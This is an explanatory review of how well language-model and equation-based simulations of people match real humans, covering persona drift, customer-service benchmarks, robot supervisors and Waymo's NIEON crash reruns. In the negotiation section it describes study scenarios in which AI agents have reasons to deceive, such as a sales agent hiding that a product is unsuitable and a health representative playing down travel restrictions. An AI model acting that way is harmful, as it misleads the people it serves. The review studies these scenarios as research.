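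Accurate answers about a trait don't prove that the trait had no influence on a simulated person's choices. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* tested simulated investors with no color preference. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B correctly reported this lack of preference at least 97% of the time, but the color named on a fund's brochure still strongly affected which fund they chose. Negative controls should therefore include choices as well as questions about the person.

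### Adding traits to the persona

The obvious remedy for drift is to state more traits so that the model has fewer to infer. Lin and colleagues do this a few traits at a time:

1. Run each persona several times under both conditions, recording the outcome and the negative controls.
2. Compute the TVD for each persona and average it over all of them. If the average is below a limit set in advance, stop.
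3. Otherwise, ask the simulated users about further traits after the conversation, in both conditions.
4. For each persona, pick one set of answers at random from the two conditions combined, and add it to the prompt for both.
5. Start again with the longer prompt and a new conversation.

Each question goes to a separate copy of the conversation, so no answer influences another. In the coaching example, the combined answers would describe an athlete 55% of the time, halfway between 70% and 40%. If both conditions had that share of athletes, both agents would score 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.69, and the false difference would disappear.

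Lin and colleagues tested the procedure on six models and three tasks. In the first task, simulated Americans read a statement favoring either a high or a low priority for border enforcement, then rated the priority of reducing illegal immigration. In the other two, the user asked an AI agent for a book or a film, and the agent praised or disparaged a particular title. Each persona began with only an age and a sex. Five of the models played 100 personas, with 30 trials per persona. Gemini 3 Flash played only ten, with five trials each, so chance may explain much of its measured drift.

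Before any adjustment, the simulated populations differed substantially between conditions for most models. This drift had fallen by the end of the procedure on the immigration survey, but the results for books and films were mixed. It fell clearly for Gemma-4-31B on both, for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-3-4B on books, and for two versions of Qwen3-30B on films. It hardly changed for some other combinations of model and topic, mainly those with GPT-OSS-20B. Lin and colleagues show these changes as curves and don't give a single number for the reduction.

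On the survey, drift increased for several models, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3, when the prompt added region, income, education and marital status. It usually fell once the prompt covered religion, and fell further when it included answers to questions about the topic itself, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. Adding a full demographic profile may therefore increase the bias, even though it looks like careful control.

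Low drift can also be a sign of a weak model. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B drifted very little on the film task, but they were also the worst at recalling their persona's stated traits after a conversation about books. A model that misses clues about the user may be just as bad at staying in character. Weak models don't always drift less, though. Gemma-3-4B drifted by far the most on the survey.

### What added traits cost

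Adding traits to the prompt can block the effect that the researcher wants to measure. One of the two immigration statements was that immigrants contribute to the economy. Lin and colleagues then added several traits to the prompt, including the person's view of how immigration affected the local economy. A real reader might change that view after reading the statement, so fixing it removes part of the statement's real effect. The question about the user's mood in the book and film tasks has the same problem. Lin and colleagues found that the measured effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which they took as a sign that bias had fallen. Part of the change could instead come from blocking real effects. Adding only traits that the AI system could not have changed would be safer.

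The procedure can also produce an unrealistic population. The 55% share of athletes comes from the model's guesses about two coaching agents. If only 10% of real users were athletes, average satisfaction would be 0.78 instead of 0.69. This matters only if athletes and other users respond differently to the agents, for example if one agent suits athletes better. A researcher can instead take the added traits from records of real users, where such records exist.

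Another drawback is that a model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) asked 1,000 people whether they would buy each of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the regular price. People bought less as the price rose, but GPT-4o-mini, playing the customer, bought most at mid-range prices and less at both extremes. When Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details of the scene, a higher product price also led it to give a higher price for the competing brand and a later expiry date, so price was not the only variable that changed.

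Fixing the competitor's price stopped that change but caused another problem. In a test with Coca-Cola, simulated customers bought the drink whenever it cost no more than the competing brand and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't know the competitor's price, and they care about things besides price.

Gui and Toubia also added traits step by step for a separate panel of real people whose traits and purchase decisions were on record. The error in the table is the average gap between the simulated and real shares of people who bought, where 0.1 means ten percentage points.

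| Traits in the prompt | Latest addition | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Demographics | 0.225 |
| 15 | Difficulty spending or saving money | 0.097 |
| 17 | Impatience | 0.099 |
| 18 | Aversion to risk | 0.141 |
| 21 | Financial literacy and numeracy | 0.171 |
| 25 | Mental accounting, decision style, environmental views | 0.203 |
| 30 | Five personality traits | 0.193 |

Adding one trait directly related to spending cut the error by more than half, but most later additions raised it again. Gui and Toubia suggest that the model was giving weight to traits that real shoppers ignore. They added the traits in only one order, so the increase may come from particular traits, such as risk aversion, rather than from the number of traits. Either way, the result supports using a few closely relevant traits rather than a long biography.

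### People with no preference

A prompt can say that a simulated nurse has no particular opinion of AI, but unrelated traits may still affect the nurse's choices. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* tested statements of no preference with five models in 477 invented situations. It counted a choice as unstable if changing an unrelated trait moved it by a total variation distance (TVD) of more than 0.15. At most 3.6% of choices were unstable when the prompt gave a definite preference, compared with 37.7% to 76.3%, depending on the model, when it said the person had no preference. Adding detailed life stories barely reduced the instability.

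Giving everyone a definite preference would reduce the drift, but it would also remove neutral people from the simulation. It can weaken the intended change as well. Giving simulated people a liking for muted colors, for example, made them less willing to take risks.

The experiments also showed that the unwanted influence entered mainly when a model attended to the description of the person's attitude to risk while comparing the options. Blocking that step reduced the drift by 72% to 88%, but it also removed nearly all of the description's intended effect on risky choices. Current models seem to have no separate route for the intended effect that a researcher could leave open.

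### Revealing the experimental design

Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. They argue that a prompt such as "the product is priced at $5" could be read as asking either what a customer does when the shop happens to charge $5 or what the customer does when a researcher sets the price at $5. The answers differ because the price a shop chooses usually carries information about the shop. No model, however capable, can answer both questions correctly from the same prompt.

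Their revised prompt explains that the price is random and gives its range. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's error on the 40 products from 0.532 to 0.397. The other GPT models also improved by between 1% and more than 60%. The information still helped after they trained GPT-4o-mini on some of the human answers and tested it on other kinds of product. Including this information in both training and testing reduced the error from 0.134 to 0.113.

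This comparison is flawed too, because the revised prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts what customers do. Some of the improvement may come from the new role. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*. They gave GPT-4o a shopping prompt based on Gui and Toubia's original one, then added a description of the study. That addition alone made purchases fall steadily as the price rose. According to the model's written reasoning, it took a price of zero for a mistake without the description, but treated the product as free with it.

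In harder tasks, describing the experimental design in the prompt was not enough. Kong and colleagues also simulated a crowdfunding game in which inventors know whether their invention is good but investors don't. An inventor can signal confidence by promising investors a bonus if the funding falls through. In the human experiment, good inventions got funded more often when inventors chose whether to offer the bonus than when chance decided. GPT-4o produced the opposite result, with or without a description of the design. It matched the human result only when the prompt also told it to update its beliefs with Bayes' rule and compare expected values. A person judging an AI system's reliability from its past answers faces a problem similar to the investors'. But a prompt that tells the model how to reason assumes part of what the experiment should find out.

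*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a review of 576 simulation studies, gives the opposite advice: simulated people should not know the hypothesis or the design, because they may act as they think the experiment expects. But this information is hard to hide. Six recent models guessed a study's purpose from its instructions in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in a pilot on fewer studies. The review also repeated five experiments under its own rules and found that reported effects often disappeared or reversed. Those rules also cover memory, interaction and other matters, so the result doesn't show how much harm knowing the design does.

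The right advice depends on whether knowing the experimental design would change a real person's behavior. Shoppers who learn that a price is random can still decide whether to buy, but users who learn that their assistant may be deliberately unreliable will check its answers more often, which ruins a test of whether they notice its mistakes. Gui and Toubia's revised prompt partly avoids this problem by stating that the customer doesn't know the design. In a long conversation, though, the model would have to keep information about the assistant out of the user's replies, and competence leakage suggests that it would often fail.

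A compromise is to tell the model only that the user's assistant was chosen at random, so the assistant's style is not evidence about the user. This gives away less, but it may not work. The investment prompts in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* stated that the brochure colors were random, but a taste for risk still raised the share choosing the riskier fund by 95.0 percentage points when that fund had the vivid brochure and by only 69.5 points when it had the muted one. Three of the five models accounted for this gap. Negative controls therefore still need to be measured when the prompt states that the assignment is random, and it is better to leave out irrelevant details such as colors.

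### Why equation-based models don't drift

Gui and Toubia write the process behind an outcome as

$$Y = \beta D + U$$

where $D$ is the condition, $\beta$ is its effect, and $U$ is everything else that matters. A fair comparison requires $U$ to be unrelated to $D$. With a language model, the researcher changes $D$ and the model may change $U$ as well. With an equation-based model, $U$ stays the same in both conditions, so a simulated driver's tiredness can't change when the researcher adds a distraction, unless someone has written an equation linking the two.

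The same property can make the model leave out real effects. In the invented driver example, where a response of more than 1.8 seconds meant a crash, three quarters of distracted drivers crashed, compared with a quarter of attentive ones. Suppose real drivers who pick up a phone also drop back from the car in front, which gives them another half second to respond. The threshold for a crash would then be 2.3 seconds, and only half of the distracted drivers would exceed it. Distraction would raise the crash rate by 25 percentage points, not the 50 calculated from the original equation.

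Using a phone makes drivers drop back, so a good simulation should include this effect. A language model might include it unprompted, because its training text describes drivers who slow down to make a call, but it might also make the driver younger or more reckless. The equation keeps the driver the same, but it includes only reactions that someone has observed in real drivers and written into it.

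## Checking simulated results against real people

Even if only the intended variable changed between conditions, the simulated people may not behave like real ones. To find out, a researcher has to run at least part of the same test with real people and compare the results.

### What has to match

A useful comparison covers the average outcome, the spread of outcomes, the size and direction of the intervention's effect, and how failures happen. A simulator can match people on one of these but not the others.

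Suppose real users make mistakes in 10% of tasks with a reliable assistant and in 20% with an unreliable one. Simulator A gives 4% and 14%, and simulator B gives 12% and 17%. (The numbers are invented.) B is closer to the real figure in both conditions, but it shows an effect of 5 points when the real effect is 10. A gets the effect exactly right. If $b_0$ and $b_1$ are a simulator's errors in the two conditions, the simulated effect is

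$$\tau_{\text{sim}} = \tau + (b_1 - b_0)$$

An error that is the same in both conditions cancels out when we compare them, so Simulator A is good enough for choosing between two assistants, but not for estimating how many users will make mistakes.

Simulation errors often won't cancel in comparisons that include bad conditions. For example, a simulated user who never loses patience may be fairly realistic with a good assistant but very unrealistic with a bad one. User drift can also make the errors differ between conditions.

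The spread of failures across users matters because an average failure rate of 10% could mean that everyone makes an occasional mistake or that a tenth of users get everything wrong. How failures happen matters because it determines the remedy. A warning might help users who trust the assistant too much, but not those who misread its answers.

People don't match each other perfectly, so the fair standard for a simulator is how closely two groups of people agree, or how consistently the same people answer when asked twice.

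### Simulated customers

Some of the most detailed comparisons use τ-bench, a test of AI customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays a customer, following written instructions such as to return an order. The agent has to follow company policy and use software tools, and a program then checks whether it left the company's database in the right state. Researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and keep everything else the same.

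In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five, so the simulated success rate was 50% by design. With US participants as customers, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

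The two averages are close only because larger errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The agent never completed the hardest tasks with the simulated customer, but it completed 30.8% of them with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Across difficulty levels, the average gap was 15.1 points. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, because the same five simulated runs were used both to identify those tasks and to score the agent on them. An agent that can complete a task one time in five will still fail all five runs about a third of the time.

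The gap also depended on dialect, at 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded less often with AAVE speakers, at 39.4% compared with 50.6%. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 33.4% for AAVE speakers and 52.1% for Standard American English speakers, although only 22 AAVE speakers in that age range took part. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A test with one standard simulated customer would not show that the agent serves some people worse than others.

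The choice of simulator affected the result too. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Sonnet 3.7 simulating the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 airline and shop tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with one.

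Simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of GPT-4o's, and 15.3% of people's turns were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to give all their details at once. When something went wrong, they often politely tried another approach, whereas a real customer might complain.

The results for GPT-4o show that a match on one measure can hide differences on others. The table compares GPT-4o's results with the agreement between separate groups of people. In every row but the last, 100 means perfect agreement.

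| Measure | Between groups of people | GPT-4o and people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 31.5 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 84.4 |
| Asking for and giving clarification | 88.0 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 72.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 73.7 |
| Average gap in the agent's success rate | 8.1 points | 9.6 points |

Judged only by the agent's success rate, GPT-4o was almost as good a substitute for people as another group of people would have been, but it wrote very differently from people. Zhou and colleagues combine the six measures into an index, on which the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7. Small differences between models on this index mean little, because it gives every measure equal weight and some measures rely on matching words.

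More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, and neither were four models trained specifically to imitate users or people. On 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini, Zhou and colleagues also tried a prompt based on their findings. It made some features more realistic but lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6.

The program that checks the database is also a poor substitute for people's judgment. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. So a simulator tuned to reproduce the program's scores could still mispredict whether customers got what they wanted.

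In both studies, people played a customer with an invented problem. Someone who has really lost a parcel may be less patient than these participants, so the simulators may be even less realistic than measured.

A test can also produce the right score without testing what it was designed to test. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the simulated customer, using seven models on 375 tasks from later versions of the benchmark. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. These violations had little effect on success, but the agent made about one fewer tool call per conversation, so it did less of the information-gathering that the task was meant to test.

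On the phone-support tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time whether Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the customer. Sonnet 4.6 followed all its instructions in 47.4% of conversations, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1-mini. A language model judged whether the simulators followed their instructions, and these figures don't measure how closely either one resembles a person.

### Simulated robot supervisors

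When a person supervises a machine, the timing of their interventions is part of how failures happen. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who watch a robot arm learn a task and take over the controls when it gets into trouble. Some earlier simulations assumed that people step in as soon as the robot makes a bad enough move.

The researchers recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's individual moves were about equally good whether or not people stepped in, but people usually took over after it had stalled or lost ground for a while. The study describes participants as intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If participants were also instructed to do this, the instructions partly explain the finding.

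Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule. Let $V_t$ be an estimate of how close the robot is to success at time $t$. The robot's progress over the last $k$ steps is

$$D_t = V_t - V_{t-k}$$

If $D_t$ is below a fixed threshold, the simulated supervisor treats the robot as stalled and is likely to take over. Above the threshold, the supervisor is less likely to take over.

The rule was poor at predicting individual takeovers. In held-out human data, it identified 60.6% of real takeovers, but only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted happened. A rule based on bad moves did worse, at 44.9% and 11.4%.

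Yet the progress rule ranked six methods of training the robot in the same order as a test with real supervisors, and the rule based on bad moves did not. Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But the test with real supervisors involved only four people and two tasks, and four other people might produce a different ranking. On this evidence, the rule could help a researcher choose a training method, but it could not show whether a supervisor would take over in time to prevent an accident.

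The supervisor's competence mattered too. The researchers estimated that people's corrections left the robot about three times as many steps from its goal as the best available move would have. Their own method, Q-OIL, treats corrections only as hints. In simulations with a perfect supervisor, methods that copy the corrections were competitive with Q-OIL, but Q-OIL had a clearer advantage when the corrections were worse. A researcher who simulated only perfect supervisors could therefore choose a method that works less well with real ones.

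### Negotiation and deception

In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 simulated conversations, varying the traits of both the person and the AI system, much as Nguyen and colleagues had proposed in their DARPA-funded design. They then had 290 real people talk to AI agents with the same settings.

In two of the five scenarios, a job candidate negotiated a salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. Each side earned points based on the terms. In the high-stakes version, one side could gain points only if the other lost the same number. In the low-stakes version, the starting date mattered less to the candidate than to the manager, so both could benefit if the candidate gave way on the date in return for a better salary.

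The other three scenarios gave the AI agent a reason to deceive. A sales agent could sell more by hiding that a product was unsuitable, an assistant could make a professional introduction by concealing that the two people's interests didn't match, and a health representative could prevent panic by playing down travel restrictions.

The researchers varied five traits of the AI agent: transparency, warmth, expertise, adaptability and theory of mind, meaning its ability to infer what the other person believes and intends. A transparent agent sometimes showed the other person its private reasoning. In the simulations, GPT-4o played both the agent and the person, who was high or low in extraversion and agreeableness. A language model scored the conversations in both studies, and the real participants also gave ratings.

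| Scenario | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring negotiations | Personality had the strongest effects | AI traits, especially transparency, had the strongest effects |
| Sales agent | Transparency lowered the model's scores for truthfulness, knowledge gained and financial benefit | Transparency raised all three scores, but people rated the agent as less truthful |
| Professional introduction | Most effects were weak or moderate | Warmth improved the model's scores but lowered people's ratings of truthfulness and of reaching their goals |
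| Travel restrictions | Transparency, adaptability and theory of mind improved communication | Transparency helped people reach their goals but lowered their ratings of truthfulness |

In the simulated hiring negotiations, extraverted candidates had warmer conversations and agreeable candidates won fewer points, as their personality descriptions would suggest. The AI agent's traits made little difference there, but with real people, transparency had strong effects. It lowered points in the high-stakes version and raised them in the low-stakes one. In both, it made people feel that they had achieved less and that the agent was less truthful.

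In the sales scenario, showing customers the agent's reasoning made things worse for simulated customers but better for real people, by the same measures. This reversal is the most worrying result for anyone relying on simulation, because a company that looked only at the simulations would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect on real people. A language model scored both sets of conversations, so the reversal can't come from comparing a machine's judgment with a person's.

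The evidence that personality matters less with real people is weaker. Only 25 of the 290 participants were low in agreeableness, and only two of the 58 in the travel scenario were. With groups of two and 56, the estimated difference between them is almost three times as uncertain as it would be with 29 people in each. Extraversion was more evenly split, with 118 high and 172 low, and its effects in the real negotiations were still only moderate. But the simulated people were designed to have clearly high or low traits, while the researchers divided real people at the midpoint of a questionnaire, so many of them may have been close to average. The researchers also couldn't assign personalities to real people, so other differences between extraverts and introverts could have influenced the results.

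These problems don't affect transparency, which the researchers assigned in both studies. But their causal method estimates a network of influences between variables without testing for significance. With 58 people in each scenario, each AI setting had at most about a dozen, so chance could explain some of the differences. The simulations also used a single model. The reversal is a good reason to test transparency with real people before relying on a simulated result, but the reversal itself needs to be replicated in a larger study.

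### Where simulations do better

Simulated people are more accurate when based on detailed information about real people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults about their lives for around two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then asked a language model to imitate each person. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

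The table shows how often the simulations matched the real person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model did not see the answers it had to predict.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
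| Simulation from survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

A simulation based only on demographics was hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey closed about two thirds of the gap between that simulation's accuracy and people's own consistency.

The richer simulations also matched the sample as a whole more closely. Simulated groups tend to vary too little and to show experimental effects that are too large. Using interviews and surveys together reduced the shortfall in variety by 57% and the exaggeration of effects by 46%, although the 46% figure is uncertain (confidence interval 27% to 73%).

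Adding the interview and survey to demographics did not improve predictions of what people did in the games, some of which involved trusting or cooperating with someone else for money. The average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with all three, compared with 0.21 when people played again two weeks later. The simulated players remained too focused on maximizing their earnings. The games are probably a better guide than the survey for tests of how people rely on AI, because they measure what people do when something is at stake.

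Simulations can also be good at predicting which interventions work. Cohen and colleagues cite a study by Cui and colleagues that repeated 156 psychology experiments with language models. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but the effects were two to three times as large as in people. *AI Behavioral Science* cites research with similar results, where predicted effects correlated strongly with real ones but were systematically too large.

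A strong correlation between simulated and real effects is enough for choosing the most promising intervention, but not for estimating how much it will help. If a simulation predicts effects of 10, 20 and 30 points and the real effects are 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is twice the real effect. A researcher who has the human results can halve the next prediction, but that correction may not work in harsher conditions.

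### Why more runs don't fix a wrong model

Researchers can compare simulated results with those of real people only in conditions that people can safely experience. When they use simulation to study conditions that are unsafe for people, they have no human results to check it against, and running the simulation more times does not provide any.

A simulated estimate can be wrong because of chance, which is sampling error, or because the simulated people differ from real ones, which is model error. If $b$ is the model error, $s$ is the standard deviation of a single run and $n$ is the number of independent runs, the expected squared error is

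$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

More runs reduce only the second term, sampling error. Suppose a researcher estimates an agent's success rate using the simulator that gave 77.8% in Zhou and colleagues' study, and treats the conversations as independent. After 25 conversations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 61% to 94%, which includes the 63.6% measured with people. After 10,000, it would run from 77.0% to 78.6%, and the researcher would be confident in a figure about 14 points too high.

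### Extending results beyond the human data

Researchers have to estimate a model's error where human data exist, then judge how well that estimate applies to conditions without such data. The best place to start is a milder version of the same condition. Testing several mild levels is better than testing one because it shows whether the simulation becomes less accurate as the condition becomes more severe.

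Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing AI agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and includes easy and hard ones. The researcher can then report whether the agents rank the same with real people as in simulation.

The researcher should also use several simulators, preferably from different developers. If their results differ by 15 points, as in Jain and Sandhu's study, at least one must be wrong by 7.5 points or more. Agreement is weaker evidence, because simulators can share a fault. Most of the general-purpose models in Zhou and colleagues' study made the agent look better than it did with people, and all five models in Nguyen and colleagues' pilot were more positive than the real team, so averaging their results would not have removed the bias.

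The strongest check is to predict a human result before collecting it. *AI Behavioral Science* recommends testing predictions on human results that researchers did not use to choose the prompts or tune the model. The DARPA-funded pilot did not meet this standard, because at two of its three levels of detail the prompt included chat logs from the same mission that the researchers used for comparison. A close match might have shown only that the models could copy the logs. The models were still too positive despite having an example of the right tone, which is more informative than a match would have been. GPT-4o-mini was the best at using this extra context to correct its tone.

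A good result to hold back is the one for the harshest condition that volunteers can safely experience, because predicting it resembles the extrapolation the researcher eventually wants to make. Suppose the question is how many errors operators miss when an AI system makes only one error in 100,000 answers. Testing this with people would take far too many trials, but volunteers can check answers from systems that make errors more often. The researcher adjusts two simulators to match people at error rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, then writes down what each predicts for 1 in 1,000. Next, 200 volunteers each check 1,000 answers that include a single error. (The numbers are invented.)

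| AI error rate | Errors missed by volunteers | Simulator with a steady rise | Simulator that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 (held back) | 31% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Not tested | 50% | 20% |

The two simulators were equally accurate at the levels used to adjust them, but their predictions for the real question differ widely. The volunteers' result has a margin of error of about 6 points, small enough to make it evidence against the simulator that levels off. The result does not confirm the prediction of 50% at 1 in 100,000, because a simulator in which misses rise to 30% and then level off would have passed the same test.

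The researcher should claim less as the simulated condition moves further from the data. For an error rate of 1 in 500, which lies between tested levels, the researcher can reasonably report a number with its margin of error. For 1 in 2,000, a rough range is safer. For 1 in 100,000, the evidence supports at most the claim that operators will probably miss at least as many errors as they did at 1 in 1,000. Even that claim assumes that people don't become more careful as errors get rarer.

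A condition can also be far from the data because it involves different people or a new cause of failure. Seshadri and colleagues show that checking a simulation with one group of speakers doesn't establish its accuracy for another. If the severe condition involves panic or the loss of someone's savings, milder tests without them can't show whether the simulation handles them correctly. In that case, the researcher should not treat the simulated failure rate as an estimate of the real one, or a simulation without failures as evidence that the system is safe.

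## Driver models and reconstructed crashes

Researchers can't test fatal crashes on volunteers, but police records often describe a fatal crash in enough detail for engineers to reconstruct it in software. A researcher can then replace one of the drivers, rerun the crash and compare the outcomes. The simulated human in these tests is usually a set of equations for when a driver responds and how hard they brake, so user drift isn't a problem, but it is difficult to decide which driver the equations should represent.

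### Rerunning fatal crashes

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reran fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates driverless taxis. All four researchers worked for Waymo, which first released the study in 2022.

Scanlon and colleagues started with the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs, witness statements and data recorders in the cars. The engineers didn't know who would use the reconstructions or why. Scanlon and colleagues then left out road users that Waymo's car couldn't replace, such as pedestrians, and crashes on roads where its taxis couldn't drive. This left 72 crashes, with 91 drivers to replace.

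In each rerun, Waymo's automated system, the Waymo Driver, replaced one of these drivers. It approached at its own speed, and the researchers timed the other party's movements so that the two still met. In 52 reruns, it replaced the driver who had started the crash with an unexpected action, such as running a red light. None of these reruns ended in a collision, because the system didn't repeat the action.

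In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 20 of these crashes by ordinary careful driving, such as slowing early. In three, another vehicle hit it from behind and no response would have helped. The remaining 16 required emergency braking or steering, and the researchers reran these with a simulated attentive human called NIEON.

| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo Driver | NIEON |
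|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

To measure injury risk, the researchers estimated the probability $p$ of a serious injury in each crash from the speed and angle of impact, then added up the probabilities:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\sum p_{\text{rerun}}}{\sum p_{\text{original}}}$$

Measuring injury risk gives credit for making a collision less dangerous as well as for preventing one. NIEON's injury risk was lower than the original driver's in five of its six collisions, although in three of the six it hadn't started to brake or swerve before the impact. The measure also gives more weight to dangerous crashes. If two crashes had risks of 0.8 and 0.2, preventing only the first would halve the number of collisions but cut the total risk by 80%.

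The difference in collisions is weak evidence that the Waymo Driver is better, because it comes from only two crashes. If the two drivers were equally good, both crashes would favor the same driver half the time. The injury result is stronger evidence, because the Waymo Driver had the lower risk in all six crashes that NIEON failed to prevent. Two equally good drivers would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time.

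Each rerun simulates what would have happened if one driver in a real crash had been different. It doesn't show whether the original driver would have avoided the crash by paying attention, because NIEON takes over from the Waymo Driver, at the speed and position the Waymo Driver chose. In one crash, NIEON's injury risk was higher than the original driver's, because the original driver had been going slightly slower than the Waymo Driver. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that a future study could have NIEON take over from the original driver instead.

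### NIEON's response time

NIEON stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents a driver who is sober, alert and always looking at the danger. Waymo's researchers acknowledge that no real driver is this consistent.

A single reaction time would model such a driver poorly, because it is often unclear when to start timing. A pedestrian running out from behind a van is a sudden threat, but a car drifting towards the lane marking becomes one gradually. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) also reports that drivers facing an oncoming car in their lane tend to wait before they respond, so reaction times from other kinds of conflict don't apply.

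Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, Waymo's own study, treat the response as a change of belief. A driver expects an oncoming car to wait, then sees growing evidence that it is turning. Someone reviewing the event marks the time $T_1$ when the first surprising evidence appears and the time $T_2$ when the build-up ends. The interval between them is the ramp-up time, and the model fits a straight line to the response times of real drivers who were watching the road:

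$$R = \alpha + \beta\,(T_2 - T_1)$$

With invented values of 0.5 seconds for $\alpha$ and 0.5 for $\beta$, a driver responds 0.6 seconds after the first evidence if the ramp-up takes 0.2 seconds, and 1.0 second after it if the ramp-up takes 1 second.

Real response times are scattered around this line. Changing the intercept $\alpha$ moves the whole line up or down, which is similar to choosing a slower or faster percentile of drivers. If the scatter follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, raising $\alpha$ by 1.28 × 0.2, or about 0.26 seconds, puts 90% of responses below the line. The match is imperfect because a new intercept adds the same delay to every response. Slow drivers may be delayed mostly in ambiguous situations, which would change the slope as well.

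After responding, NIEON brakes, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in less than 0.3 seconds. The software tries braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, then keeps the best result. A real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) used a driving simulator to study how people make this choice, since earlier experiments had mostly measured response times.

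Waymo also uses NIEON as a pass mark for its software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 13,000 simulated emergencies based on San Francisco and Phoenix. In each of the 35 groups of scenarios, the system must do at least as well as NIEON at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries. The company uses a smaller intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes that part of the test stricter. The researchers, who also worked for Waymo, report that the system passed but don't give the intercepts or the scores.

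Because NIEON inherits the system's speed and position, this comparison can't detect a system that gets into emergencies too easily. If the automated car approaches a crossing too fast, its reference driver does too. If both then hit a pedestrian, the system still passes the test.

NIEON may no longer be Waymo's benchmark. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) cites a June 2026 company post that introduces a new reference model for human collision avoidance. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* proposes a single model that covers the choice, timing and execution of a response.

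### How the reference driver decides the verdict

A simple braking calculation shows how much depends on the reference driver. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an obstacle 50 m ahead and can brake at 7 m/s². To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that braking reaches full strength at once. If the driver responds after $r$ seconds, the car needs this distance to stop:

$$20r + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 7} = 20r + 28.6 \text{ m}$$

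A driver who responds in 1.0 second stops after 48.6 m, just short of the obstacle. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds has 20 m left to brake and hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 20}$, or about 11 m/s.

| Driver | Distance at which the driver detects the obstacle | Response time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster person | 50 m | 1.0 s | Stops 1.4 m short |
| Slower person | 50 m | 1.5 s | Hits at 11 m/s |
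| Automated system | 50 m | 0.2 s | Stops 17.4 m short |
| Automated system with reduced range | 30 m | 0.2 s | Hits at 6 m/s |

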